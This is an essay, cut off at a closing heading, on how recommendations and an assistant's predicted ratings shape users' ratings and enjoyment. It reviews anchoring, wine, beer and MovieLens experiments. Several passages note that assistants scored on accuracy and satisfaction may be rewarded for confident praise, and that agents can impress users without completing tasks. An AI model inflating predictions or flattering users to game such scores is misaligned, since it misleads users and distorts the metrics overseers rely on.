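# How recommendations change the experiences they predict

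## How a prediction about enjoyment can help make itself true

A recommender system is software that suggests items such as films, songs or restaurants, usually by predicting how much a person will like each one. Many recommenders show the prediction as a number of stars beside the item, and an AI assistant can say "you will love this". Someone who has read the prediction may then enjoy the item more, or rate it higher, than they would have otherwise. Computer scientists call a prediction that influences the outcome it predicts a performative prediction. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of research on such predictions, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) list product recommendation among the uses where a model's output commonly affects the data it later learns from.

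Suppose an assistant recommends a bottle of wine and tells the user to expect 4.5 stars out of 5. The user buys the bottle, drinks a glass that evening and gives it 4.5.

### What could explain the match

The assistant may have predicted correctly from the user's past ratings, and the user would have given the wine 4.5 without hearing any prediction. Or the prediction may have changed the tasting, because the user expected an excellent wine, paid more attention to it, and enjoyed it more. Or the wine may have tasted like any other decent red, and the user chose 4.5 because that number was already in mind. A log of predictions and ratings would look the same in all three cases.

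Ratings also depend partly on luck. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of the film recommender MovieLens, treats a rating as the sum of the film's general appeal, how generously the member rates, how well the film suits that member, and the noise of the occasion, such as mood and company. No forecast can anticipate the noise. When MovieLens members rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart, they gave exactly the same number of stars 49% of the time. A single match at 4.5 is therefore weak evidence for any explanation.

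A high prediction can also reduce enjoyment. A user who expects a 4.5-star wine may be disappointed by a pleasant, ordinary one and give it 3 stars, when they would have given it 3.5 without a prediction. The log then shows an error of 1.5 stars, half a star of which was caused by the prediction itself.

Sensory science, the study of how people perceive things like food and drink, has terms for this. *Blind liking* is how much a person likes something when told nothing about it. *Expected liking* is how much they think they will like it before trying it, and *informed liking* is how much they like it when they try it after being told about it. Expected liking can differ from the assistant's number, since a sceptical user who reads "4.5 stars" may expect only 4. *Assimilation* is a shift in informed liking from the blind level towards the expected one, and *contrast* is a shift away from the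 expected level, as with the disappointing bottle.

Researchers usually read all of these off a rating scale, so the terms do not separate what a person felt from the number the person wrote down. Nor do they cover whether the wine was a good choice in the first place. That takes three more quantities:

- *Selection value* is how much better the recommended item is for the user than the alternative when no prediction is shown for either.
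- The *experience effect* is the change in what the user feels that is caused by hearing the prediction.
- The *report effect* is the change in the user's rating that the prediction causes without any change in what the user felt.

Suppose the alternative was the user's usual wine. For simplicity, suppose also that a user who hears no prediction gives a rating equal to their enjoyment. The figures below are invented.

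| Case | Usual wine, no prediction | Recommended wine, no prediction | Enjoyment felt after the prediction | User's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good information | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Changed tasting | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Changed rating only | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| A mixture | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Backfire | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The difference between the first and second columns of figures is the selection value, the difference between the second and third is the experience effect, and the difference between the third and fourth is the report effect. In the mixed case these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the rating is one star higher than the usual wine would have received. The assistant's records for the evening contain only the final column.

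Selection value differs from accuracy. If the assistant correctly predicts 4.5 stars for a wine, but the usual wine would also have earned 4.5, the user gains nothing from the recommendation. A recommendation can also help the user despite a poor forecast, as when the assistant predicts 5 stars for a wine worth 4 and the usual wine is worth less than 4.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies and weather forecasts

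The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the general phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined it, roughly, as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a new way, which then makes the belief true. He asks the reader to imagine a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it within two days.

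Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. A forecast of rain changes how many people carry umbrellas but, for practical purposes, does not change the rain, so a meteorologist can judge past forecasts by comparing them with rain gauge readings. Nobody can check the rumour about the bank in that way, because the bank's eventual failure is no evidence that it was in trouble before the rumour spread. Merton expected people to miss this. He wrote that the prophet will point to the course of events as proof of having been right all along.

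The assistant's prediction of 4.5 stars could resemble either the weather forecast or the rumour. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) suggests telling them apart by changing the belief and seeing whether the outcome changes. When a student does well under a teacher who thinks highly of them, the question is whether they would have done worse under a teacher who expected little. The equivalent test for the wine is to pour the same bottle for the same user with a prediction of 3 stars, or with none. A lower rating would suggest that the original prediction influenced the user, while another 4.5 would suggest that the assistant knew what they would like. But a user can taste a wine for the first time only once, so experimenters compare groups of people who are given different predictions.

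Biggs also relaxes Merton's condition that the belief start out false. The belief need only be arbitrary, meaning that a different belief would have produced a different reality. This suits the wine example better, because a wine may not have a "true" score for a user before the user has tasted it under some set of conditions.

The placebo response is the closest of Biggs's examples to the wine. A patient's pain eases because the patient believes a treatment relieves it. Unlike a bank run, this requires only one person's expectation. Researchers can measure the effect by giving a real painkiller to two groups, openly to one and secretly through an intravenous drip to the other. Both groups receive the same drug, so any difference in pain comes from what the patients believed. Serving the same wine with and without the assistant's prediction isolates the effect of the prediction in the same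 way.

Biggs insists that the predicted outcome must actually come about. If the teacher only imagines that the student has improved, that is confirmation bias, not a self-fulfilling prophecy. Whether the wine prediction meets this condition depends on what the assistant predicted. If "4.5 stars" was a prediction of enjoyment, a pure report effect leaves it false and only makes it look true. If it was a prediction of the rating the user would enter, a report effect makes it true, as an experience effect would. Many recommenders learn from ratings and predict them, but a user choosing a bottle will probably take the number as a promise about the wine.

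Predictions can also backfire. Merton mentions in a footnote the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that keeps it from coming true. Fybish and Susnjak give a medical example in which a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital, staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well. The failed prediction is good for everyone involved in that case, but when the prediction about the wine backfires, the evening is worse.

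### Why the effect matters for evaluation

Developers commonly score a recommender by how closely its predictions match the ratings that users later give. This is a sound test only if the predictions don't affect the ratings, but there is reason to think they do. People who have just seen a number tend to give one closer to it, an effect called *anchoring*. Adomavicius and colleagues reported an experiment in which made-up predictions shifted viewers' ratings of a television episode (in *Proceedings of the RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making*, edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011). MovieLens displays its predicted ratings next to films, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists these displayed ratings as a possible source of bias in the site's data. It adds that the site records when members entered a rating but not when they watched the film, which makes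 the influence of its recommendations harder to detect.

The MovieLens data do suggest a limit to the effect. Chen and colleagues looked at 551 cases in which a member said how they expected to rate an unseen film and then rated it at least a day later. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the site's predictions correlated only 0.34 with the later ratings, and films that the site predicted at five stars averaged 3.8. Whatever pull the displayed numbers had, they did not come close to making themselves true. (They may still have had some, since without them the average could have been lower.)

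The members' own guesses did much better, with a correlation of 0.69, but people who have stated a guess may stick to it when they rate the film. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at 238 films that members had rated at least a month earlier and then reported as unseen. These ratings came before the guesses, so the guesses could not have influenced them, and the correlation was still 0.67. This is good evidence that the guesses reflected real knowledge of the members' tastes. However, members who had forgotten seeing a film may still have vaguely remembered how much they liked it, and these films were older and more widely rated than those in the main sample.

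Missing ratings cause a different problem, because people mostly try what they expect to like. Members later rated 10.2% of the unseen films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they expected to give one star. If an assistant predicts 2 stars for a wine and the user never tries it, there will be no rating to correct the prediction if it was wrong.

The other common measure is to ask users how satisfied they are. An airline's records show whether an assistant booked the right flight, but only the user can report whether they enjoyed a wine. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, add that the same reply can satisfy one person and disappoint another, depending on what each expects and has asked for before, so general measures of quality do not establish whether it served a particular user. They trace the use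 of satisfaction for evaluating conversational systems to a 1997 framework for spoken dialogue. In their own data, 90 people rated 6,474 assistant replies from 1 to 5 in tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a gift, and a score of 4 or more counts as satisfied. A small influence that raises a rating from 3 to 4 is therefore enough to change a reply from a failure to a success.

Researchers also use satisfaction as the standard for judging other measures. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) compared how closely several automatic metrics matched users' self-reported satisfaction in ranking systems. The best metric reached a rank correlation of 0.78. If predictions inflate the satisfaction users report, metrics chosen this way may reflect that inflation too.

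When success can be checked independently, satisfaction can prove a poor guide to it. In *GAUGE* (2026), three annotators rated 150 transcripts of agents carrying out tasks, and their satisfaction ratings gave essentially no information about whether the task had succeeded. The study did not test predictions of enjoyment, and the annotators were judging conversations between agents and simulated users rather than their own. But it shows that an agent can leave a good impression without completing the task, and in the wine example there is no independent measure of success to compare with the impression.

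A prediction can improve both the assistant's measured accuracy and the user's reported satisfaction. In the case where only the rating changed, the assistant's forecast error fell from one star to zero and the user's reported satisfaction rose by one star, but the user enjoyed the wine no more than the usual bottle. Developers who select assistants on these scores may reward confident praise as well as good choices.

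Assistants have also begun to make purchases for people. Forlini (2026) reported in December, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, that OpenAI had opened its Dots assistants to subscribers paying $20 a month. These assistants can buy things through accounts the user connects. According to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

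Some researchers on recommender systems hold that predictions mainly change the ratings people give, while many sensory scientists hold that expectations change the experience itself. Researchers who study disappointment stress the harm that high predictions can do, and theorists of performative prediction judge a prediction by what it causes. Three questions remain in dispute: whether the experience changes or only the report, how much of a prediction's accuracy comes from knowledge rather than from the prediction's own effect, and whether enjoyment that a prediction created benefits the user.

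## The view that predictions change ratings rather than enjoyment

Many researchers on recommender systems treat the effect of a displayed prediction as a measurement error, in which the prediction changes the rating users report but not how much they enjoy the item. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, call the effect "preference pollution", which they define as an influence of recommendations on the preferences users state after consuming an item, where designers and users normally expect none. That definition would also cover a real change in enjoyment. The argument that only the rating changes depends on a series of experiments that began in 2003.

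### Rating the same film twice

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked MovieLens users to rate films they had already rated. Users who saw no prediction gave much the same ratings as before. Others saw a "predicted" rating that the researchers had set one point above or below the user's own earlier rating, and their new ratings tended to shift in the same direction. They had watched the films long before, so the prediction could not have changed how much they enjoyed watching them.

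The same researchers varied the rating scale and found that users rated fairly consistently across scales. According to *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, MovieLens later removed a legend explaining what each rating meant, and the broad trends in ratings stayed the same. Users' ratings therefore seem fairly robust to changes in the rating form, but not to a prediction shown beside it.

Uncertain memory could explain the result. In the standard account of anchoring, a person starts from the number shown and adjusts it only until it seems plausible. Suppose a user vaguely remembers a film as worth somewhere between 3 and 4 stars. The user would adjust a displayed 2 up to 3 and a displayed 5 down to 4. If uncertain memory were the only cause, the effect should mostly disappear when people rate something they have just seen.

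### An invented rating for a television episode

Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang tested this in three laboratory experiments, which they reported in the 2011 workshop proceedings edited by Felfernig and colleagues and then in a 2013 journal article, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars in half-star steps. One group saw no prediction. The others saw a made-up rating of either 1.5 or 4.5, presented as the system's estimate of how they would rate the show. Some saw this number before the episode, and others saw it afterwards, just before rating. The researchers told some of those who saw it beforehand that the system was at an early stage of development and that its estimate was tentative.

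| When viewers saw the number | Description of the system | Mean rating after seeing 4.5 | Mean rating after seeing 1.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | No warning | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | No warning | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode | Tentative | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

The group without a prediction gave a mean rating of 3.22. The 0.70-star gap in the top row is an effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation) of 0.71, which is medium to large by the usual convention. These viewers had just finished the episode, so hazy memory is unlikely to explain the gap.

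The "after" groups provide the best evidence for the view that predictions change ratings. A prediction shown after the episode cannot change how much viewers enjoyed it while watching, yet it produced almost as large a gap as a prediction shown beforehand. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that the anchor probably works while the viewer is forming a response, rather than by preparing the viewer to enjoy or dislike the show.

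The reported finding of no timing effect (*p* = .885) comes from comparing the average ratings of everyone who saw a number before the episode with those of everyone who saw one after it. High and low anchors would roughly cancel out in both averages, so the relevant test is whether the gap between high and low depended on timing (*p* = .634). The gap was 0.15 stars wider when the number came first. With about 30 people in each group, the published means and standard deviations give a 95% range of roughly −0.5 to 0.8 stars for that difference. The experiment therefore shows that a number can change ratings without changing the experience, but it can't rule out a sizeable additional effect on the experience when the number comes first.

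Compared with the group that saw no prediction, a prediction of 1.5 stars lowered the mean rating by 0.44 stars and a prediction of 4.5 raised it by 0.26. Only the reduction was statistically significant. But 1.5 was further than 4.5 from the ratings viewers would have given without a prediction, so the larger reduction doesn't show that low predictions are more powerful than high ones. The low prediction moved ratings about 26% of the way towards itself and the high one about 20%, a small difference for groups of this size.

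The bottom row of the table is the main objection to the view that people merely copy the predicted number. In the classic anchoring experiments of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a number from a wheel of fortune influenced people's guesses about the United Nations, although everyone could see that it was random. If a predicted rating worked in the same way, a warning about the system should have made no difference. But with a warning, the gap fell to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. The 2013 article concludes that the effect is "not a purely numerical or priming-based effect". Viewers apparently took the number partly as evidence, and gave it less weight when they had reason to doubt its source.

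This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The workshop paper reports an effect size of 0.16 under the tentative description, but its means and standard deviations imply about 0.27. It also tests the two gaps separately and finds only one significant, which does not show that the gaps differ. They differ by 0.45 stars, with a standard error of about 0.35, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

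Even if the warning did matter, it could have changed only the ratings. A viewer hesitating between 3 and 3.5 might defer to a credible system and ignore a doubtful one, but enjoy the episode equally in both cases. Or a credible prediction might have made the episode funnier. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the researchers gave the warning only to people who saw the number before the episode.

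### Real predictions, raised and lowered

A working recommender would not normally show people random ratings, so for the second experiment the researchers built a live system using the ratings they had collected in the first. It predicted how each of 197 new participants would rate shows they had not seen, and picked one with a prediction between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. Before watching the show, each participant saw either the real prediction, the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction.

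The third experiment used jokes, so that each person could respond to many predictions. The 61 participants first rated 50 jokes to give the system data for its predictions. They then rated 40 more, each shown with a prediction. Ten of these predictions were genuine, and the researchers shifted the other 30 up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. In the later sessions, participants also rated ten jokes with no prediction.

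People in these experiments rated different items, so the researchers measured how far each rating was above or below the system's unshifted prediction.

| Prediction on display | Television shows | Jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by 1.5 stars | +0.40 | +0.53 |
| Real prediction | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| None | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Lowered by 1.5 stars | −0.12 | −0.53 |

People shown a raised prediction rated the television shows 0.52 stars higher than people shown a lowered one (*d* = 0.53). Compared with the group that saw the real prediction, neither the rise (*p* = .088) nor the fall (*p* = .098) was clearly significant.

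About half of these participants happened to watch the same comedy. Among them, raising the prediction had a significant effect compared with showing the real one, while lowering it did not, the reverse of the first experiment. The researchers attributed such asymmetries to the particular show. Compared with the group shown no prediction, the two shifts were similar, at +0.28 and −0.23. For the jokes, they were +0.57 and −0.49. The three experiments together give little reason to think that low predictions affect ratings more than high ones.

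For the jokes, mean ratings rose steadily as the displayed prediction moved from 0.53 stars below the real one to 0.53 stars above it, with no sign of levelling off. On average, each extra star on the display added about 0.35 stars to the rating. The effect varied a great deal between people. The correlation between the shift and a person's rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so at least one participant tended to give lower ratings when the display was shifted higher.

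The same calculation for the television shows gives about 0.17 stars per star. Suppose a user would have given a wine 3.5 stars without a prediction, and the assistant displays 4.5. If predictions affected wine ratings as much as they affected ratings of jokes and television shows, the user's rating would rise to between 3.7 and 3.9. This distortion is real but much too small to make a bad prediction look perfect.

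Later studies have repeated the finding with songs and films. The 2022 review by Adomavicius and colleagues reports about the same slope, with ratings rising 0.35 stars for each extra star in the displayed prediction. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues still treated it as established that a displayed prediction pulls ratings towards itself.

### Does the format of the number matter?

According to the *scale compatibility* hypothesis, people give a displayed value more weight when its scale matches the scale of their answer. For example, someone rating a joke out of 5 can use a prediction of "4.5 out of 5" directly, but would have to translate a mostly filled bar into a number. This gives a way to test whether predictions change enjoyment or only ratings. If reading a prediction makes a joke funnier, the improvement should show up however the person reports it. If the prediction only biases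 the report, its effect should be larger when the scales match.

Sakamoto (2010), in *The Impact of Collective Opinion on Online Judgment*, applied this reasoning to the opinions of a crowd instead of a personal prediction. In an online experiment, 207 people rated how interesting they found some news stories on a five-point scale. Some saw an invented average rating of 2 or 4 beside each story. Others saw an invented count of readers who had found it interesting, either about 80 or about 2,400. Participants gave higher ratings to stories with higher invented averages. One group preferred these stories although people who saw no opinions preferred the others. The counts had no detectable effect. Sakamoto concluded that people had used the averages as anchors and that the stories had not become more interesting to them.

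The two kinds of information differ in meaning as well as format, though. An average of 2 out of 5 means readers were unimpressed, while a count of 80 could just mean that few people had seen the story. Sakamoto also cites an earlier experiment in which similar counts did influence which of two stories people preferred. The counts may have been a weak signal for this task.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, kept the information closer to constant and changed how they displayed it. They tried seven displays of predicted ratings for jokes, including numbers, stars, graphical bars and a binary display. All seven biased the ratings people gave. The study's appendices report the effect of shifting real predictions up or down by one star. With an exact number, ratings after a raised prediction were 0.80 stars higher than after a lowered one.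 A vaguer number reduced this gap only slightly, to 0.77. The gap was 0.67 with stars alone, 0.48 and 0.49 with the two graphical displays, and 0.45 with the binary display.

Graphics might reduce the bias because people process pictures differently from numbers, or because a picture is in a different format from a numerical answer. To distinguish these explanations, a second experiment also varied the response format, with some participants answering on a graphical scale.

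| Display | Response | Gap between raised and lowered predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Number | 0.79 |
| Graphic | Graphic | 0.70 |
| Number | Graphic | 0.55 |
| Graphic | Number | 0.49 |

The graphical display lost most of its advantage when people also answered graphically. The gap was about 0.22 stars larger when the display and response formats matched, while the type of display had no significant effect of its own for these predictions. A joke is unlikely to become funnier because the answer form resembles the display, so this part of the effect, roughly 30% of the gap in the matched conditions, is very probably a change in people's ratings rather than their enjoyment.

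The other 70% of the effect remains when the formats differ, so scale compatibility does not explain it. It could come from other influences on the reported rating, such as deference to the system when a person is unsure, or from a change in how funny the joke seemed. The same question arises in experiments on what people will pay for songs, where predictions in stars still influence offers in cents.

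Some further evidence suggests that the bias comes mostly from showing people explicit ratings. The 2022 review describes a study of "top-N" lists, which show a user the items that a recommender ranks highest. Lists with predicted ratings biased people's later ratings in the usual way, but lists without them had no discernible effect, even when participants knew that the items were recommended for them. An assistant that says "you will love this" gives more information than a place on a list but less than a numerical rating. Adomavicius and colleagues leave the influence of textual information to future work, so an assistant's praise may not have as large an effect as a number, or may have a larger one.

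### What the bias does to a recommender's data

Cosley and colleagues identified three problems that biased ratings could cause, and Adomavicius and colleagues repeat them. The bias can contaminate the data that a recommender learns from, make its predictions look more accurate than they are, and let someone manipulate the system for gain. All three arise even if users enjoy every item exactly as much as they would have without a prediction.

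The contamination occurs because many recommenders infer a person's tastes by comparing their ratings with other people's. Suppose two users would both give a joke 3 stars, but one sees a prediction of 4.5 and the other a prediction of 1.5. If ratings shift by 0.35 stars for each star between the prediction and the rating a user would otherwise give, they rate the joke about 3.5 and 2.5. The recommender then has evidence that their tastes differ, although its own predictions caused the difference. Predictions can also lead two people to give the same rating to an item that one of them liked more.

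Whether such errors build up depends on how strongly people follow the displayed ratings. *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (2024) gives an extreme example in which every user copies a product's past ratings. If the first rating is 1, all later ratings are also 1, and the average stays at 1 even though the product's true quality is 4.36.

The laboratory effect is much weaker than that. Suppose a recommender overestimates an item by one star, and this makes users' ratings 0.35 stars too high. If its developers retrain it on those ratings alone, its next predictions will be 0.35 stars too high, and the ones after that about 0.12. The error shrinks because users' ratings still mostly reflect their own opinions. Real recommenders are more complicated because they keep old ratings and use ratings of one item to predict ratings of others. In 2022 Adomavicius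 and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the biases accumulate or correct themselves. They also noted that little research had examined whether a prediction's influence lasts for a day, a week or a month.

The joke experiment suggests roughly how much the bias can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. If a system overestimated every joke by 1.5 stars, its forecasts would be 1.54 stars too high on average, measured against jokes that people rated without a prediction. But when people could see the inflated forecasts, their ratings were only 0.97 stars below them. More than a third of the system's error would therefore be missing from its own records.

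The benefit to a recommender that is already right on average seems smaller. The root-mean-square difference between the real prediction and the rating was about 1.07 stars for jokes rated with no prediction on display, and about 0.99 for jokes rated with the real prediction on display. There was no improvement for television shows. If people simply moved 35% of the way from their own opinion to the displayed number, the difference for jokes should have fallen to about 0.70. Perhaps much of the disagreement is noise in how people pick a number of stars, which displaying a prediction does not remove. The comparison is also rough, because only about half of the participants rated jokes without predictions, and they did so at the end. Still, these results suggest that displaying a prediction hides a consistent bias better than scattered errors.

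Manipulation is the remaining problem. In the workshop paper, Adomavicius and colleagues mention that Netflix, which then rented out discs, filtered its recommendations by which titles were available. A retailer could go further and raise the predicted ratings of whatever it wanted to sell. Buyers' ratings would then partly support the inflated predictions, and the recommender would learn from those ratings. Cosley and colleagues found that users can detect a system that manipulates its predictions, which may limit how far a seller could inflate them. But to correct a particular rating for the system's influence, users would also have to know what rating they would have given without seeing the prediction.

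## The view that predictions change the experience itself

Many sensory scientists instead assume that what people know about a food or drink helps produce its taste, as its aroma and temperature do. If so, a wine may really taste better to someone expecting 4.5 stars than it would without that expectation.

If expectation is part of tasting, a rating raised by a prediction may be accurate because the wine was more enjoyable. Blind tasting then measures only how much people like a wine they know nothing about, and people seldom drink wine that way. Adomavicius and colleagues instead treat the rating people give without a prediction as the correct one, and call a departure from it a bias.

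### How far an expectation moves liking

The standard experiment measures blind, expected and informed liking for the same product. Participants rate it after tasting it without information, after reading the information without tasting it, and after doing both. Researchers can then calculate the *assimilation ratio*, the share of the gap between expected and blind liking that shows up in informed liking:

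(informed − blind) / (expected − blind)

A ratio of 0 means the information made no difference, and a ratio of 1 means people liked the product exactly as much as they expected. A negative ratio indicates contrast. If a user would give a wine 3.5 stars blind, but expects 4.5 after hearing the prediction and then gives it 3.8, the ratio is 0.3. When expected and blind liking are close together, the ratio is unreliable because the calculation divides by a number near zero.

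The joke experiment's figure of 0.35 stars per displayed star resembles an assimilation ratio, but it is based on the displayed number instead of the person's expectation. For a user who doubts the display, the assimilation ratio would be higher than the figure based on the display.

Proserpio, Fia and colleagues (2020), in *Winemaking Byproducts as Source of Antioxidant Components*, used this design to test beetroot puree enriched with phenols, a group of antioxidant compounds. The phenols came from unripe grapes that wine growers discard. Such extracts can make food sour and astringent, so the researchers wanted to know whether favorable information about the ingredient would compensate. They told participants that using the extract made food production more sustainable and might benefit health. The 101 participants rated four purees on a scale from 0 ("greatest imaginable dislike") to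 100 ("greatest imaginable like").

| Phenol extract in the puree | Blind liking | Expected liking | Informed liking | Assimilation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 58.8 | 52.7 | 0.20 |
| Low | 53.6 | 56.6 | 53.9 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 49.7 | 56.2 | 52.3 | 0.40 |
| High | 48.9 | 55.4 | 49.9 | 0.15 |
| All four | 50.9 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 0.22 |

Informed liking was 1.3 points above blind liking, and expected liking was 5.9 points above it, a ratio of about 0.22. But the blind and informed means, each with a standard error of about one point, did not differ reliably, so the true ratio could easily be zero.

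Proserpio and colleagues base their case for assimilation on differences between individuals. For three of the purees, they plotted how much each person's liking rose from the blind to the informed tasting against the gap between that person's expected and blind liking. The slopes were 0.65, 0.72 and 0.84, and they took any positive slope as a sign of assimilation.

That test is too easy to pass, because the blind score is on both axes. A person who happens to rate the puree ten points too low in the blind tasting will appear both to expect ten points more and to gain ten points. If the three scores vary equally and are equally correlated with one another, the shared blind score alone produces a slope of 0.5, even when the information has no effect. The steeper slopes exceed 0.5, which suggests that people who expected more also gave higher informed ratings. However, someone who approves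 of sustainable food might raise both their expected and informed ratings without tasting any difference.

The ratio is not always near 0.2 either. Proserpio and colleagues cite earlier studies in which health information did increase liking, for pomegranate and açaí juices, among others.

Informed liking is still a rating, so some experimenters have tried to separate effects on the experience from effects on the report by varying when people receive the information.

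### Learning about the vinegar before or after the beer

Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006), in *Try it, you'll like it*, offered pub customers an ordinary beer and "MIT brew", their name for the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. They randomly assigned the customers to three groups. One group never learned about the vinegar, one learned about it before tasting, and one learned about it after tasting but before stating a preference.

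Nearly 400 customers at two pubs in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took part in three versions of the experiment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew*. In one version they judged the two beers, and in the other two they chose which one to get a full glass of. In the last version, customers who knew about the vinegar and still chose the MIT brew mixed it themselves.

In the two versions that used Budweiser, customers who knew nothing about the vinegar and customers who found out after tasting tended to prefer the MIT brew, but those who knew beforehand did not. When the researchers used Samuel Adams instead, the first two groups split about evenly between the beers. In each version, customers who knew beforehand liked the MIT brew significantly less than the other two groups did, and those two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

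The timing matters because it helps separate three explanations. People might dislike the idea of vinegar in beer and rate the beer lower regardless of its taste. They might reinterpret the taste afterward, deciding that an odd note they had noticed was unpleasant. Or the knowledge might change what they taste as they drink. The first two should also lower ratings when people learn about the vinegar after drinking. Customers told before drinking and those told after had the same information when they answered, and differed only in what they knew while drinking. An effect that appears only with advance information therefore suggests that the knowledge changed the taste itself.

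Anchoring doesn't explain this result well, because people were told that the beer contained vinegar, which gave them no number to anchor on, and they responded by choosing a glass, not by rating the beer on a scale.

However, early information might matter without changing the taste, because it arrives before customers have formed an opinion. Customers who have already decided that the MIT brew is better may be reluctant to change their minds.

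*Expectations influence sensory experience in a wine tasting* (Siegrist and Cousin, 2009) reported the same pattern with a critic's score, which is closer to an assistant's prediction. According to Scientific American's *Grape Expectations*, 136 people tasted a red wine that the critic Robert Parker had scored 92 out of 100. Before tasting, one group heard the real score and another heard a false score of 72. Of two more groups, one heard 92 and the other heard 72 after tasting but before rating the wine. A control group heard no score. Everyone rated the wine from 1 to 10 and said how much they would pay for a bottle.

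When people heard the score before tasting, those told 72 rated the wine lower than those told 92. When they heard it after tasting, the ratings did not differ significantly. People who heard the high score in advance were willing to pay the most. Siegrist and Cousin concluded that the information had affected the experience itself as well as people's overall assessment afterwards.

The wine-tasting result conflicts with the television experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues, in which a number shown after the episode moved ratings almost as much as one shown before it. The tasks differed in ways that could matter. The viewers saw a prediction of their own rating, on the five-star scale they would use, while the tasters heard somebody else's opinion on a hundred-point scale. A sip of wine also lasts a few seconds, whereas a viewer has to sum up a whole episode, which makes it easier for an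 outside number to influence the rating.

Chance could also explain the conflict. The 136 people were divided among five groups, so each had about 27. With groups that small, an after-tasting effect as large as the one in the television experiment (a little over half a standard deviation) would fail to reach significance about half the time. The beer experiments are better evidence because they involved more people and the pattern appeared three times.

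Almenberg and Dreber (2011), in *When Does the Price Affect the Taste?*, also varied when tasters received information, in this case a wine's price. Revealing a high price before the tasting raised ratings considerably, but only among women. Revealing a low price did not reduce ratings. The effect among women gives the timing argument limited support, since an effect that appears in only one subgroup may be a coincidence.

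### False prices

A price is a useful test because it suggests quality without suggesting a particular rating. *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine* (Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues, 2021) describes a tasting at a public event at the University of Basel. Each of 140 visitors tasted three Italian red wines twice, once without a price and once with one. The wines cost 10, 32 and 65 Swiss francs a bottle. The researchers gave some visitors a false price, either 40 francs for the cheapest wine (four times its real price) or 16 francs for the most expensive (about a quarter of its real price). Visitors marked how much they liked each wine on a line from 1 to 6.

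| Wine | No price | True price | False price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap (10 francs, falsely priced at 40) | 2.53 | 2.53 | 3.04 |
| Expensive (65 francs, falsely priced at 16) | 2.36 | 2.60 | 2.36 |

The false high price raised the pleasantness of the cheap wine by about half a point, which put it above the 32-franc wine. The false low price did not significantly reduce the pleasantness of the expensive one. Without prices, visitors showed no reliable preference among the three wines.

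The rise is less certain than reported, because the published *p*-value of 0.02 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives just under 0.05. The experiment also does not establish that high prices help more than low prices hurt. The rise was 0.51 and the fall 0.24, a difference of 0.27 with a standard error of about 0.36.

Other wine studies have produced conflicting results on the asymmetry. Almenberg and Dreber's results resemble those of Werner and colleagues, but *Half-Blind Tasting* (Goldstein, 2019) found that presenting a wine as cheap affected ratings more than presenting it as expensive. An assistant's developers could not safely conclude from this evidence that praise improves an experience and criticism does no harm.

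Visitors in Basel also rated how intense each wine tasted, and the false prices had no detectable effect on those ratings. If people had just given higher-priced wines higher marks on every question, the intensity ratings should have risen too. But a visitor might believe that expensive wine is more pleasant without believing that it is stronger, and rate the wines according to that belief.

Information can also outweigh a real difference between products. Masset and Raub (2023), in *The impact of wine tasters' expectations on wine quality ratings and willingness-to-pay*, ran three experiments, each with 24 to 34 hospitality students. In one, they served two wines that a wine publication had scored 90 and 96, but told half the students the scores in reverse. Both groups tended to prefer the wine they believed had scored 96. The preference was weaker among the misinformed students, so the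 wine itself also had some effect.

Another experiment by Masset and Raub shows how easily a change in the way people report their ratings can look like a change in taste. Students rated three wines without any information about them, then learned that critics had given the wines 93, 97 and 93 points. Masset and Raub then served two of the same wines again without identifying them. The average ratings rose from 70.7 to 83.8 for one wine and from 76.1 to 86.7 for the other. The students may have enjoyed the wines more because they now expected excellent ones. They may also have used the scale differently after learning that wines like these receive scores in the nineties.

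### Recent studies of labels

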